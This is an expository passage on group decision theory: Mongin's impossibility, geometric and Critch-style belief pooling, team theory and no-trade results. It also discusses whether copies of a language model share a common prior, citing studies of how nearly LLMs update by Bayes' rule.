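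| Group, geometric pooling | 0.5 | −2 | 0.504, 0.122, 0.374 | −0.74 | 0.805, 0.195, 0 | 0.01 |

Both gentlemen favor the duel before and after the news, and both groups reject it at first. After the news, the linear group averages the gentlemen's new probabilities and still rejects the duel. But if it had updated its own earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule, it would have given s₁ a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, and accepted the duel, which would have had an expected utility of 0.08. So the group's choice depends on whether it pools before or after updating. Such a group may abandon plans it made for exactly the situation it faces, and someone could offer it a sequence of bets that together guarantee a loss.

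### Pooling beliefs geometrically

The group in the last row does not have this problem. For each state, it takes the square root of the product of the gentlemen's probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. The news rules out s₃ but doesn't change either gentleman's odds for s₁ against s₂, which are 17 to 1 for the first and 1 to 1 for the second. The group's odds therefore stay at the square root of 17, about 4.1 to 1. The linear group's odds fall from 5 to 1 before the news to 2.6 to 1 after it, even though the news gives no reason to favor either s₁ or s₂ over the other.

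Dietrich proved that geometric pooling is the only method that works in general. He assumed that the group maximizes expected utility, that it updates by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same event, and that small changes in the members' preferences never make its preferences jump. He also kept a minimal Pareto condition, which applies only when all the members have the same probabilities for every event. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probability for each state must be proportional to

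p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × ... × pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where the weights wᵢ are zero or more and add up to one. These weights need not match the weights on utilities. Both sets may depend on what the members value but not on what they believe.

If everyone learns that the state is either s or t, each member's odds between s and t stay the same, and so do the group's. The group's odds can therefore depend only on the members' odds for those two states. The odds of s against t also equal the odds of s against r times the odds of r against t, and the rule for combining the members' odds must preserve this relation. The only continuous rules that do so raise each member's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers add up to one because the group must adopt the members' probabilities when they all agree.

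The chain needs a third state, and the theorem fails when there are only two, because any informative event then leaves a single state. Everyone becomes certain, and Bayes' rule places no useful restriction on the group. If every weight is positive, the geometric group also updates correctly when only one member learns an event, because the group assigns probability zero to any state that member rules out.

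Geometric pooling has costs that the duel does not show. Suppose that two members have the same utilities and want to predict when a project will finish:

| | Early | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Member 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Linear pooling | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both members give an early finish a probability of 0.20, but geometric pooling gives the group a probability of 0.29. The group would therefore accept a bet that pays 3 if the project finishes early and loses 1 otherwise, although each member expects to lose 0.2 on it. Merging "on time" and "late" into one state would return the group's probability of an early finish to 0.20. Linear pooling gives the same probability however finely the states are divided.

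Dietrich acknowledges this advantage of linear pooling but gives it limited weight. He argues that an ideal agent would always use the most detailed list of states, and that real people change their own probabilities when given a more detailed list. His minimal Pareto condition permits the unwanted bet because the members disagree about other events, and agreement on one event might rest on conflicting beliefs about others. Nothing in the project example suggests that their agreement does, so overruling the members there is a drawback. Dietrich conjectures that no method can both update by Bayes' rule and satisfy Gilboa and colleagues' stronger condition, unless one member dictates the group's beliefs.

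Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, question whether one theorem should settle both a group's beliefs and its values. What a group should believe is a question about evidence, while how much each member's welfare should count is an ethical question, so the two may call for different principles. They obtain Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities from a Pareto condition that applies only to events whose probabilities nearly everyone would agree on in the limit. For example, people with very different smooth probability distributions for an unknown quantity will all assign a probability close to 1/2 to the event that a digit far along in its decimal expansion is even. Their condition does not restrict the group's beliefs.

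### Keeping every unanimous preference

Another solution is to keep the full Pareto condition and give up the fixed utility function. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider two people who jointly acquire a machine that will act for both of them. At the planning stage, they choose a policy, a rule for what the machine does after each possible series of observations. The policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one person's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each person calculates expected utility with their own probabilities.

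A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights, where E₁ and E₂ are the two people's own expectations. This is because the machine can choose between policies at random, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Critch then treats the weights as the probabilities of a hidden coin flip. If the coin lands on 1, which has probability w₁, the world works as person 1 believes and the machine should maximize person 1's utility function. Otherwise, the same is true of person 2. The best policy for this imaginary problem also maximizes the original sum. A machine that solves the imaginary problem updates its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule, so after any observations it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to those observations, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1.

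If the two members with opposite values start with equal weights and s occurs, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The machine now values a at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and b at −0.6, so it chooses a. If s does not occur, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8 and it chooses b. Both members wanted this act, which chooses a if s occurs and b otherwise, but a group with fixed equal weights is indifferent between a and b.

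In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. Sharing the cake would give each of them 20. If the robot instead gave Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each would expect 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities cannot give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always shares the cake. If her weight is higher or lower, it favors the same person whatever the color. At the boundaries it is indifferent between sharing and favoring that person, so the other still gets at most 20. If the weights shift with the color, Alice's becomes 0.9 when the cake is red, and the robot gives it all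 to her.

The robot does not turn every disagreement into a bet. If Alice gave red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, the weights would move only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still share the cake because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

As the weights shift, the person whose predictions were better gets more influence over the machine's goals. In the duel, the gentlemen gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to there being no better weapon, so learning that there was none would change equal weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The group would then care more about the first gentleman's survival, although the news has no bearing on whose life is worth more. Critch presents the shift as settling a bet that the parties had reason to make in advance.

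The same dispute arises over whether a group should want to settle such bets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is desirable because tastes cannot be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may show that at least one party is mistaken. They count a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would prefer it to sharing only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. Critch's solution is therefore better suited to separate parties who need a reason to cooperate than to a group trying to judge what is best for its members.

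Critch's theorem also assumes that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge and that they still disagree. Aumann's theorem rules this out for parties with a common prior, so the bets depend on a difference in priors. Critch notes that the assumption is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she has not, because she would want to learn from him before settling on a policy. The theorem does not determine the starting weights, because even a machine that serves only one party is Pareto optimal. The parties may also have reason to misreport their beliefs and their alternatives to a deal.

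### How the two solutions fit together

Dietrich requires weights that do not depend on beliefs, while Critch requires weights that change as evidence arrives. Their theorems do not conflict, because each drops a different part of the combination that Mongin proved impossible. Dietrich's group always has one state-independent utility function, but it may overrule unanimous members if their probabilities differ. Critch's group never overrules a unanimous preference at the planning stage, but the value it places on an outcome depends on what has happened. If all the members have the same probabilities, both solutions reduce to Harsanyi's. In Dietrich's, the geometric mean of the members' probabilities is then the probability function they already share, and in Critch's, every observation multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

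Mongin had already noticed that a group can satisfy every version of the Pareto condition if its utilities may depend on the state. It can do this by adding up the members' own expected utilities, as Critch's machine does. Mongin did not think this resolved the paradox. Choices depend only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so a group whose utilities may vary freely between states has no definite beliefs. He then tried a system that allows utilities to depend on the state but still determines each member's probabilities. He found versions of the impossibility there too, although they needed stronger assumptions about how much the members' utilities differ.

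When the members have the same utilities, the shifting weights leave the group's utility function unchanged, and Critch's machine is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Its prior is the linear average of the members' priors, and it updates that average by Bayes' rule. With the gentlemen's probabilities from the duel, the new weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give s₁ a probability of 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.833. This is the result Bayes' rule required, which averaging with equal weights did not give.

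A group whose members have the same utilities can respect all their unanimous preferences and update consistently. To do this, it has to average their priors once, before the evidence arrives, and then keep a record of the weights. Dietrich's theorem allows this because it covers rules that derive the group's preferences only from the members' current preferences. Those preferences don't show how well each member predicted earlier observations, and Dietrich notes that making the weights depend on current preferences would not fix linear pooling.

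## Groups with one prior and different evidence

A common prior guarantees shared probabilities only until one member receives evidence the others lack. Before the logs arrive, Harsanyi's theorem applies to A and B's choice among rules even if they value the outcomes differently. Afterwards their posteriors can differ, and if their utilities differ as well, Mongin's impossibility applies to them as it would to two strangers.

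### Before, during and after the evidence

Economists call the planning stage "ex ante". At the interim stage, each member has only its own evidence, and at the last stage, "ex post", all the evidence is public. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) sorts definitions of an efficient rule by the stage at which they measure the members' welfare. It also separates definitions that allow for the members' incentives, such as a reason to misreport evidence, from those that ignore them, which makes six definitions in all.

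Leaving incentives aside, a rule is efficient at a given stage if no other rule would make some member better off at that stage without making another worse off. At the interim stage, the other rule must leave no member worse off, whatever evidence that member might have received.

Suppose a fair coin will give 100 to one of two traders and nothing to the other, and each trader's utility is the square root of the money it receives. Agreeing to split the money gives each a utility of about 7.1, while agreeing to keep whatever they get gives each an expected utility of 5, the average of 10 and 0. At the planning stage, both prefer to split. At the interim stage, when they know how the coin landed, the lucky trader prefers to keep the money, and any rule that leaves it no worse off must let it keep everything. Keeping is therefore efficient at the interim stage but not at the planning stage.

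A rule that is efficient at the planning stage is also efficient at the interim stage. If some other rule were at least as good for every member on any evidence, and better for one member on some evidence, it would also be better at the planning stage, where members average over the evidence they might receive.

Even so, Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may reject a rule that is efficient after allowing for incentives. This can happen because efficiency takes into account all the evidence the members might have had, while they vote on the evidence they do have. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can resist such a rejection, and they prove that some rules are both efficient and durable. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules: A Reformulation*, studied how the limits of contracting depend on when the agents commit themselves. For example,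 the two traders would both sign a contract to split the money on the day before the toss, but not on the day after.

### Betting against both instances

A bettor can exploit two instances at the interim stage. Suppose that A's log is alarming, B's is reassuring, and both instances want the pair to have as much money as possible. A buys a ticket from the bettor for 0.50 that pays 1 if the build fails, because A thinks the ticket is worth 0.5625. B then sells the bettor an identical ticket for 0.20, because B thinks it is worth 0.125. If the build fails, the bettor pays 1 to A and collects 1 from B, and if it succeeds, neither ticket pays. Either way, the pair loses 0.30.

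No single expected-utility maximizer with this goal would make both trades, because it would need a probability of at least 0.50 to buy and at most 0.20 to sell. But the loss does not show that either instance made a mistake. Suppose the bettor makes both offers whatever the logs say:

| A's log | B's log | Probability | Trades | Pair's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarming | alarming | 0.2125 | A buys | 0.294 |
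| alarming | reassuring | 0.1875 | A buys, B sells | −0.300 |
| reassuring | alarming | 0.1875 | none | 0 |
| reassuring | reassuring | 0.4125 | B sells | 0.155 |

Weighted by their probabilities, these gains add up to 0.07, so the pair profits on average. If the instances cannot communicate, no other rule does better, because the pair's total is the sum of the two trades and each instance already trades as well as its own log allows. If they shared their logs, they would avoid the certain loss in the second row by declining both offers, and their expected gain would rise to about 0.13.

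The bettor is sure to profit only if they know both logs and offer the bets only when the logs conflict in this way. The offers are then evidence about the logs. An instance that knew the bettor's policy would infer what the other log contained, revise its probability to 0.30 and refuse to trade. This is the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem.

### Agreement that rests on different evidence

The members of a group can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose both logs are alarming and the ticket costs 0.70. A and B have the same prior and utilities, and both put the probability of failure at 0.5625, so neither buys the ticket. An instance with both logs would put the probability at 0.79 and buy. Linear pooling doesn't help, because it also gives 0.5625. Pivato and Tchouante treat such complementary ignorance as an objection to the Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues.

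If A and B pool only their probabilities of failure, the geometric mean is 0.5625 again, but geometric pooling gives the right answer if they pool their probabilities for all eight states. Each instance's posterior for a state it has not ruled out is the prior probability divided by 0.40. The geometric mean is therefore proportional to the prior on states 1 and 5, which neither has ruled out, and failure gets 0.79. The same calculation works for any common prior and any positive weights, and always gives the posterior of an agent with all the evidence. However, an instance that reports probabilities for all eight states also reveals which log it has read, so the pair has in effect shared its evidence.

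Another way to handle the interim stage is to make the group respect a unanimous preference only when it is common knowledge. Nehring (2004), in *The veil of public ignorance*, considers members who already agree on a utilitarian standard for cases without uncertainty, so they judge an outcome by adding up their utilities. He asks how they should extend the standard to acts whose results depend on the state. As de Clippel (2010), in *Comment on "The Veil of Public Ignorance"*, states the result, Nehring imposes two requirements:

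- If it is common knowledge that one act gives at least as high a total as another in every state, the group ranks it at least as high.
- If it is common knowledge that every member prefers one act to another, so does the group.

Nehring proves that the group can meet both requirements exactly when its members have a common prior. The requirements conflict in the bet on the tests and the server, where the agents had no common prior. In every state, one agent's gain was the other's loss, so by the first requirement the group should not prefer the bet to doing nothing. But it was common knowledge that both agents expected to gain, so by the second requirement the group should prefer the bet.

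With a common prior, the group must rank acts by the members' total expected utility, calculated from the prior. Suppose one act has a higher total than another on average. The members can then divide the difference among themselves, state by state, so that each expects to gain whatever its evidence. The group must prefer this divided version of the first act to the second act, because it is common knowledge that every member does. The divided version has the same total as the first act in every state, so the group must be indifferent between those two and must therefore prefer the first act to the second. Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a utilitarian standard. They derive both the common prior and the rule of adding up utilities from a monotonicity condition and a Pareto condition limited to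 commonly known agreement.

De Clippel shows that other standards of fairness don't fit the interim stage so well. Suppose A and B stake one unit each on a fair coin that neither has seen. It is common knowledge that both are indifferent to the bet, so a group that respects their attitudes must be indifferent too. But a group that dislikes inequality would prefer no bet whichever way the coin lands. De Clippel proves that this conflict arises for a very large class of common priors.

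Nehring's ranking uses the prior even after the logs have arrived, which can look perverse. If both logs are alarming, A and B would both rather hold the build than ship it, yet the group ranks shipping above holding, because shipping has an expected utility of 1 under the prior. Nehring's second requirement allows this because A cannot rule out that B's log is reassuring, so their agreement is not common knowledge. The group ranks the rule "ship unless both logs are alarming" higher still, at 3.9375, and following that rule means holding the build in this case. The ranking is a sensible guide only if the options include rules that use the members' evidence.

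### The theory of teams

Choosing the best such rule is the subject of the theory of teams, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed. Radner published a general treatment in 1962, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. A team is a group whose members have the same utility function and the same prior but act on different evidence. Let eᵢ(s) be the evidence that member i receives in state s, and let rᵢ be the member's rule, which gives an action for each piece of evidence it might receive. If P is the common prior and u the common utility function, the team chooses its rules to maximize

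Σₛ P(s) × u(r₁(e₁(s)), ..., rₙ(eₙ(s)), s).

The sum contains no posteriors. The team has one probability function and one utility function, so it maximizes expected utility, but it can choose only rules under which each member's action depends only on that member's own evidence.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, suggest picturing team members as computers that an engineer programs to get the most out of the whole system when the channels between them have limited capacity. They studied a manager who divides a scarce resource among factories, each of which knows only its own production conditions. They measured the value of communication as the increase in expected output over no communication. A single exchange, in which the manager announces a price and each factory replies with the quantity it would want, raised expected output exactly as much as having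 the factories send the manager everything they knew. As the number of factories grows, the percentage loss compared with complete communication tends to zero. These results depend on output being a quadratic function of the resource and of each factory's decisions.

A smaller case shows how a team can act as one agent even when its members disagree. There are two equally likely states, and A and B must each name one. Each receives a signal that is right with probability 0.7, and the two signals are independent given the state. The pair earns 1 if both name the actual state, 0 if both name the wrong one, and −1 if they name different states.

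| Rule | Both right | Both wrong | Different answers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Both always name the first state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both follow A's signal | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

The first two rules require no communication. Without it, each member can follow its signal, do the opposite, always name the first state or always name the second. None of the sixteen combinations earns more than 0.50, and choosing among them at random doesn't help. If A can tell B its signal, the pair earns 0.70, so by Groves and Radner's measure the message is worth 0.20. A reply from B would add nothing, because if the signals agree, the pair would name the state they indicate anyway, and if they conflict, both states are equally likely.

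Suppose the two cannot communicate and have agreed to always name the first state. A's signal points to the first state and B's to the second, so A gives the first state a probability of 0.7 and B gives it 0.3. Their beliefs now differ, but both name the first state, and their joint behavior is still optimal under the prior and their utility function, given that neither can see the other's signal. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* describes such a team as a single rational individual with imperfect recall, like a person who answers twice and, each time, cannot remember what they knew the other time.

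The members may miss the best rule if each improves only its own part. If A follows its own signal, B does best to follow its own, because B then expects 0.07, compared with −0.37 for naming the other state. Neither member can gain by changing alone, so the pair stays at 0.07 when it could get 0.50. The members therefore have to choose the rule together, which can be hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Ten members with ten possible signals and two possible actions each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of rules.

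### Whether strong evidence is a reason to abandon the rule

A member should sometimes follow the rule even when its private evidence shows that the rule's answer is wrong. Suppose B becomes certain that the second state is the actual one, while A will name the first as agreed. If B also names the first state, both are wrong and the pair earns 0. If B names the second, their answers differ and the pair earns −1.

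This holds for the best rule in any team. Suppose that on some evidence B's posterior favored a different action, assuming that A kept to its part. Changing the rule for that evidence alone would then raise the team's expected payoff at the planning stage by B's expected gain times the probability of the evidence, so the original rule would not have been the best. The best rule already depends on the strength of the evidence. If both signals were right 90% of the time, following one's own signal would yield 0.63, compared with 0.50 from always naming the same state, so the best rule would be for members to follow their signals.

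The argument holds only if B's posterior comes from the same prior that the team used to choose the rule, and if the members share one goal. After the toss, the lucky trader has no reason of its own to split the money, even if the agreement was wise, and would do so only under a binding contract or the threat of a penalty. Groves and Radner set the question of incentives aside. Maskin (2001) notes in *Roy Radner and incentive theory* that much of incentive theory's interest comes from members having different preferences.

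Payments can sometimes turn separate goals into a shared one. In a scheme by Theodore Groves that Maskin describes, each member reports what each option is worth to it, and the group chooses the option with the highest total reported value. Each member receives a payment equal to the total value the others reported for that option, plus or minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. Each member's utility therefore rises and falls with the group's total, so it can do no better than report honestly. The scheme requires each member's utility to be the value of the option plus the money it receives.

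Members with the same goal can still have a reason to depart from a rule if they learn something the plan left out. If B finds out that it can send A a message after all, the rule that earns 0.50 is no longer the best available. Even a vote would improve on that rule. Suppose the pair names the first state unless both members vote to switch, and each votes to switch when its signal points to the second. The pair then earns 0.70, as much as if A had shared its signal, because each vote conveys the voter's signal.

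B also needs some confidence that A will keep to the rule rather than follow its own signal. If B's signal points to the second state, B should still name the first state as long as it thinks there is at least about a 25% chance that A will keep to the rule. Below that, B does better to follow its own signal, and if A has similar doubts about B, the pair again earns 0.07.

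## Whether shared weights amount to a common prior

The rules that let a team act as one agent work only if each member's posterior comes from the prior that the team used to choose them. Copies of one model seem to meet this condition without anyone arranging it. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

- Fixed weights turn each context into one probability distribution over outputs.
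- The contexts of two instances differ only in the evidence they contain.
- The rule that turns contexts into probabilities is equivalent to updating one joint distribution by Bayes' rule.
- Therefore the instances have a common prior and differ only in their private information.

Copies of a program can follow identical rules without having a common prior. Suppose each copy gave a build a 0.9 chance of failing if the copy's own context had an even number of words, and 0.1 otherwise. Two copies could have common knowledge of both context lengths and still disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out for agents with a common prior.

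### Copies as agents with private signals

Luo and colleagues treat copies of a model as agents and assume they have a common prior. In their setup, each agent receives the question and a private signal, such as a tool result or an extra document, and its forecast is the common prior conditioned on both.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had copies of Aloe, a small model fine-tuned on medical text, answer questions about biomedical research. In each pool of 4, 8 or 12 copies, one copy chosen at random received the abstract of a relevant paper, and the rest saw only the question. Aloe answered 87.57% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.10% without it. Averaging the copies' probabilities gave an accuracy of 71.66% for 4 copies, 67.20% for 8 and 66.17% for 12. Under the betting scheme that Luo and colleagues propose, each copy learned how much to stake on its own forecast, and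 the average weighted by stake was about 87% accurate with 4 and with 8 copies.

A common prior would explain why the simple average gets worse. The uninformed copies know only the question, which the informed copy also knows, so pooling everyone's evidence would produce just the informed copy's evidence. The group should therefore adopt that copy's forecast, however many uninformed copies there are. The simple average instead counts the same uninformed opinion 3, 7 or 11 times. Weighting copies by their confidence does not reliably fix this. In a second experiment, on synthetic forecasting questions, the evidence often made the informed copy's forecast more accurate but closer to even odds, and weighting by confidence did worse than simple averaging.

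None of this shows whether the copies share a prior. Averaging would also have failed if the informed agent had started from a different prior. The scheme's central guarantee, that each agent does best to report its true probabilities, holds whatever the agents' priors are, so the scheme's success is no evidence that the copies share one. A test would compare Aloe's forecast without an abstract to the average of its forecasts with each abstract it might have received, weighted by how likely Aloe thought each abstract was.

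### What two instances can have in common

Random sampling can make two instances diverge even though they share the same fixed weights. Each instance's own reasoning becomes part of its context, so after a few hundred words two instances with identical instructions have different contexts, although neither has observed anything new.

An ideal Bayesian agent would not change its opinion of a build because of an unrelated random draw. But written reasoning is also useful, since a model can calculate on the page something it could not produce at once. A theorist could treat the result as a private signal, but only by giving up the usual assumption that agents already know everything that follows from their evidence.

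A more serious problem is that further training can make copies of a model differ. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two versions of one pretrained model. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The only difference in training was that one version learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other from the users' actual choices. On new users, the first version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%.

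Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from another model's internal activity. Using these probes, they found that after the same rounds the two versions held different probabilities about what the user cared about, and that the first version's were closer to the ideal. Transplanting the first version's internal beliefs into the second improved the second's recommendations, but they remained worse than the first's.

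Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor can disagree even when given the same evidence. A defender of the argument could treat the ancestor's probabilities as the common prior and the fine-tuning as private evidence. This would work only if fine-tuning changed a model's probabilities as Bayes' rule would, which is as doubtful as the same claim about a teacher's influence on a student. The same problem arises for models that keep training after release, because each copy's experience changes its weights instead of being added to its context.

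People who call two AI systems "the same" can therefore mean several things, which have different consequences for belief:

| What the two have in common | What that involves | Consequence for their beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One original training run, perhaps with different fine-tuning afterwards | They may respond differently to the same text |
| Weights | Every parameter is identical | The same text gives the same probabilities |
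| Context | Both read the same text | They have the same evidence, but the same probabilities only if their weights also match |
| Activations | Identical weights, and contexts that begin with the same text | Their probabilities were identical until the texts diverged |
| Memory | Both can read the same stored notes | They have more evidence in common, including evidence from earlier sessions |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads. The usual kind of language model processes text in order, so its activations for a passage depend only on that passage and on what came before it. Suppose an instance writes some code and the software then adds a request to check the code for security flaws. The check uses the activations that the instance computed while writing. If the software puts the new instructions at the beginning instead, the checking instance reads the same code with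 different activations. (Even identical text can produce slightly different activations on different hardware, but the differences are usually tiny.)

The argument for a common prior requires AI instances to share weights, not just pretraining. They don't need to share context, because the members of a team are supposed to have different evidence.

### Instructions that look like a different prior

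The premise that contexts differ only in evidence fits two instances that have read different logs, but it fits less well when their instructions differ. Suppose A is instructed in its context to act as a pessimistic reviewer, and B to act as an optimistic project manager. Before either reads a log, A gives the build a 0.50 chance of failing and B gives it 0.20. Neither instruction mentions this build, so the instructions seem to have changed the prior rather than the evidence.

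One reply is that the instruction is evidence about who is writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of writer, and an instruction to be pessimistic makes some kinds much more likely than others. If one kind tends to say 50% and another 20%, a model that predicts these numbers after the two instructions has only conditioned one distribution over texts on two different openings. On this account, A and B have a common prior, and their roles are part of their private information.

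A prior over texts is not a prior over the world, so the probability that a pessimistic reviewer will write "50%" is not the probability that the build will fail. The roles would be evidence about the build only if builds failed more often when someone asks an instance to be pessimistic. They may fail slightly more often then, because managers want pessimistic reviewers for risky projects, but that would not justify a gap between 0.50 and 0.20.

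Suppose A and B can see each other's instructions, and that this is common knowledge and does not change their probabilities. A would pay 0.35 for a ticket that pays 1 if the build fails, and B would sell one at that price. Each expects to gain 0.15, and both know it. By Bonanno and Nehring's no-bet condition, they therefore have no common prior about the build, although they condition the same distribution over texts.

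A defender could still say that 0.50 is the opinion of a character the model is playing, and that the model's own opinion would appear elsewhere, perhaps in the probability it gives to a later log line reporting a failure. Whether that helps depends on who or what holds the belief. The objection also does not affect the simplest case, in which developers give every instance the same instructions but different logs.

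Some evidence suggests that instructions matter less as other evidence accumulates. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested models on biased coins and found that a series of observed flips outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. The models often began with mistaken priors, and their errors came mainly from those priors rather than from how they updated. But coin flips are easy to interpret. A role that changes how an instance interprets evidence, as the opinions about wiring did in the pump example, could keep two instances from agreeing however much evidence they both read.

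The premise also requires that an instance's context contain everything it privately knows. The experimental evidence is more favorable to the argument here. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model playing twenty questions had to choose a target secretly and answer yes or no to a user's guesses. The target implied by its answers shifted from turn to turn, which suggests that the model had no settled choice beyond what the text recorded. If so, the context describes an instance's information better than any transcript would describe a person's.

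### A test of Bayesian updating

The remaining premise is that the rule mapping contexts to probabilities is Bayesian. An instance's answers to one question, taken one context at a time, can never refute this, because some prior always fits the beliefs of a single agent. A test can refute the premise only if something links the answers to each other.

A model can supply the link itself, because it also assigns probabilities to the text it is about to read. Suppose an instance gives the build a 0.60 chance of failing and is about to learn whether a colleague has seen the same fault. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. After "yes" it would put the chance of failure at 0.70, and after "no" at 0.30. The average of these, weighted by its own probabilities, is

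0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54.

Under any prior, the present probability of an event equals this average, so no prior yields the instance's 0.60. Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Aaronson's bound on the number of messages depends on the same property.

A bettor who knew the four numbers could use the gap of 0.06 to take that amount from the instance whatever the answer is. The bettor sells the instance a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the build fails, and pays the instance 0.24 for a promise of 0.40 if the answer is "yes". The instance considers both prices fair, and has now spent a net 0.36. After the answer, the bettor buys the ticket back at the instance's new price. If the answer is "yes", the instance receives 0.70 for the ticket and pays the promised 0.40. If it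 is "no", the instance receives 0.30 for the ticket. Either way it gets back 0.30 and has lost 0.06.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) adapts the test to data whose order does not matter. In its example, a drug company has results for 50 patients and uses a language model to generate results for 50 more. The generated results add no information about the drug, so the model's forecast for a given patient should be the same, on average, whether or not it has first generated results for others. In experiments on synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the test on short runs of generated data, but their forecasts drifted over longer runs.

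Those models are now several generations old, but drift has also appeared more recently and in a more ordinary setting. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, for which the exact probability of every answer is available. The model answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The paper reports that the model's probabilities drift in the early rounds, even though its only new information is its own earlier answers.

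### How nearly models update by Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used a different method, comparing a model's updates with those its own likelihoods imply. For example, they measured the probability a model gave to Shakespeare and to Jane Austen as a speaker's favorite author, before and after the speaker mentioned preferring social observers. They also measured how probable the model considered that remark from an admirer of each author. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two authors should be multiplied by the ratio of these last two probabilities. Separate instances supplied the prior, the likelihood and the posterior, so the test bears directly on whether the probabilities of different instances fit one distribution.

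Across five families of models, with 6,460 comparisons for each model, the actual changes always correlated with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion, and it generally rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, none with many more than 15 billion parameters, and they warn against extrapolating to larger ones.

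Correlation is also a lenient measure, because a model that always updated half as far as it should, in log odds, would still score 1. All the tested models updated too little. Imran and colleagues report gradients of about 0.30 to 0.48 for the smaller and larger models of each family, where 1 would be correct. In the build example, an instance with a gradient of 0.48 would go from 0.30 to about 0.42 after an alarming log, instead of 0.5625, and to about 0.20 after a reassuring one, instead of 0.125.

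Such an instance could still have a prior. Its forecasts exactly match those of a Bayesian agent for whom an alarming log has a likelihood of 0.63 if the build will fail and 0.37 if it will not. They conflict only with the instance's stated likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25. If an instance's beliefs consist only of its forecasts, a team of under-reacting copies may have a common prior on which logs are weak evidence. If its beliefs also include its stated likelihoods, no prior fits even one copy.

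In other settings, models react too strongly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) estimated the beliefs of reasoning models (models that write out long chains of thought before answering) as experimental data arrived. One of its measures is the slope relating each change in belief to the belief before it. The slope is zero for a Bayesian agent, because its current beliefs don't predict which way they will move next. The measured slopes showed overreaction. The models discarded most of their prior at the first update, and later updates were better calibrated. This paper and the work by Imran and colleagues cover different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they rule out any single correction factor.

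The order of the evidence matters too, although under Bayes' rule it should not. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models came close to Bayesian updating by default. But the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and instructing the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove such effects. Two instances that read the same two documents in opposite orders could therefore disagree. Both of the fine-tuned flight assistants were insensitive to the order of rounds, so training on a narrow task can apparently remove the effect. The length of an interaction also matters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updating was roughly Bayesian in the early rounds of a strategic interaction but declined as the interaction went on.

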